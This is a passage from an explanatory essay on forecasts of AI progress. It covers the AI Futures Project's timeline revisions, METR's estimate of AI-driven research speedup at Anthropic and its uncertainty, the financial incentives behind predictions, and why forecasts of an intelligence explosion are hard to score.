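The team's own forecasts have moved later, then earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the latest Claude model was so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further shortening.

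Within a week after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

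Much of this depends on one calculation. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. AI's contribution is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with their finding that progress had been slower than in the scenario, because total progress can be behind the scenario while the current rate is ahead of it.

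The inputs are uncertain, however. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives METR's 95% interval for the speed-up as 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that the central figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be. With a speed-up of 1.1, the same 80% guess would mean that progress is only 8% faster with AI.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a date from the speed-up. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of the methods rely on METR's report and Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

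The team has moved its forecast both earlier and later, and revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice. But a forecast that moves by years within twelve months is not yet a good basis for plans that depend on a particular date.

### Money and temperament

AI companies can attract investment by convincing people that superintelligence is close. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's views with predictions by two company heads. Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

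Warnings can also be profitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's charge that some company heads who warn about AI want regulation that would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI and would himself benefit from lighter regulation. Organisations that study AI risk have an interest too, since donors are more likely to support them if the risk seems urgent. Discounting everyone with an interest would leave few people to listen to, so it is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check the evidence. That is hard to do with METR's report because Anthropic redacted much of it.

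Fisher and Severini argue that these disagreements come less from technical knowledge than from different views of history and technological change. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to mood, adding that he is "mildly depressed". Technical knowledge matters for some questions, such as whether small experiments can replace large ones, but you can't tell whether a trend will continue for another ten years just from knowing how a neural network works.

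### No earlier explosions to learn from

People have predicted something like the Singularity for over a century. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in 1909 and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. These failures are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating curves and predicting dates, but they don't show that every later prediction will fail, because neither man had machines that could do research.

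A weather forecaster who says there is a 20% chance of rain can look back at hundreds of such days and see whether it rained on about a fifth of them. Nobody can do this for intelligence explosions. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert by the end of 2028, and another gives 60%. If it happens, the second forecaster will have given the outcome three times the probability the first did. If it doesn't, the first will have given the outcome only twice the probability the second did (80% against 40%). Either result would be fairly weak evidence about which of them had judged the chances better.

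Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to score. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Eighteen people can't represent a whole field, but the question is about a test result and a measurable consequence. A similar forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model has already been checked. In August 2026, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model was badly wrong about the next three months, and Lifland and colleagues say they haven't reached strong conclusions about why.
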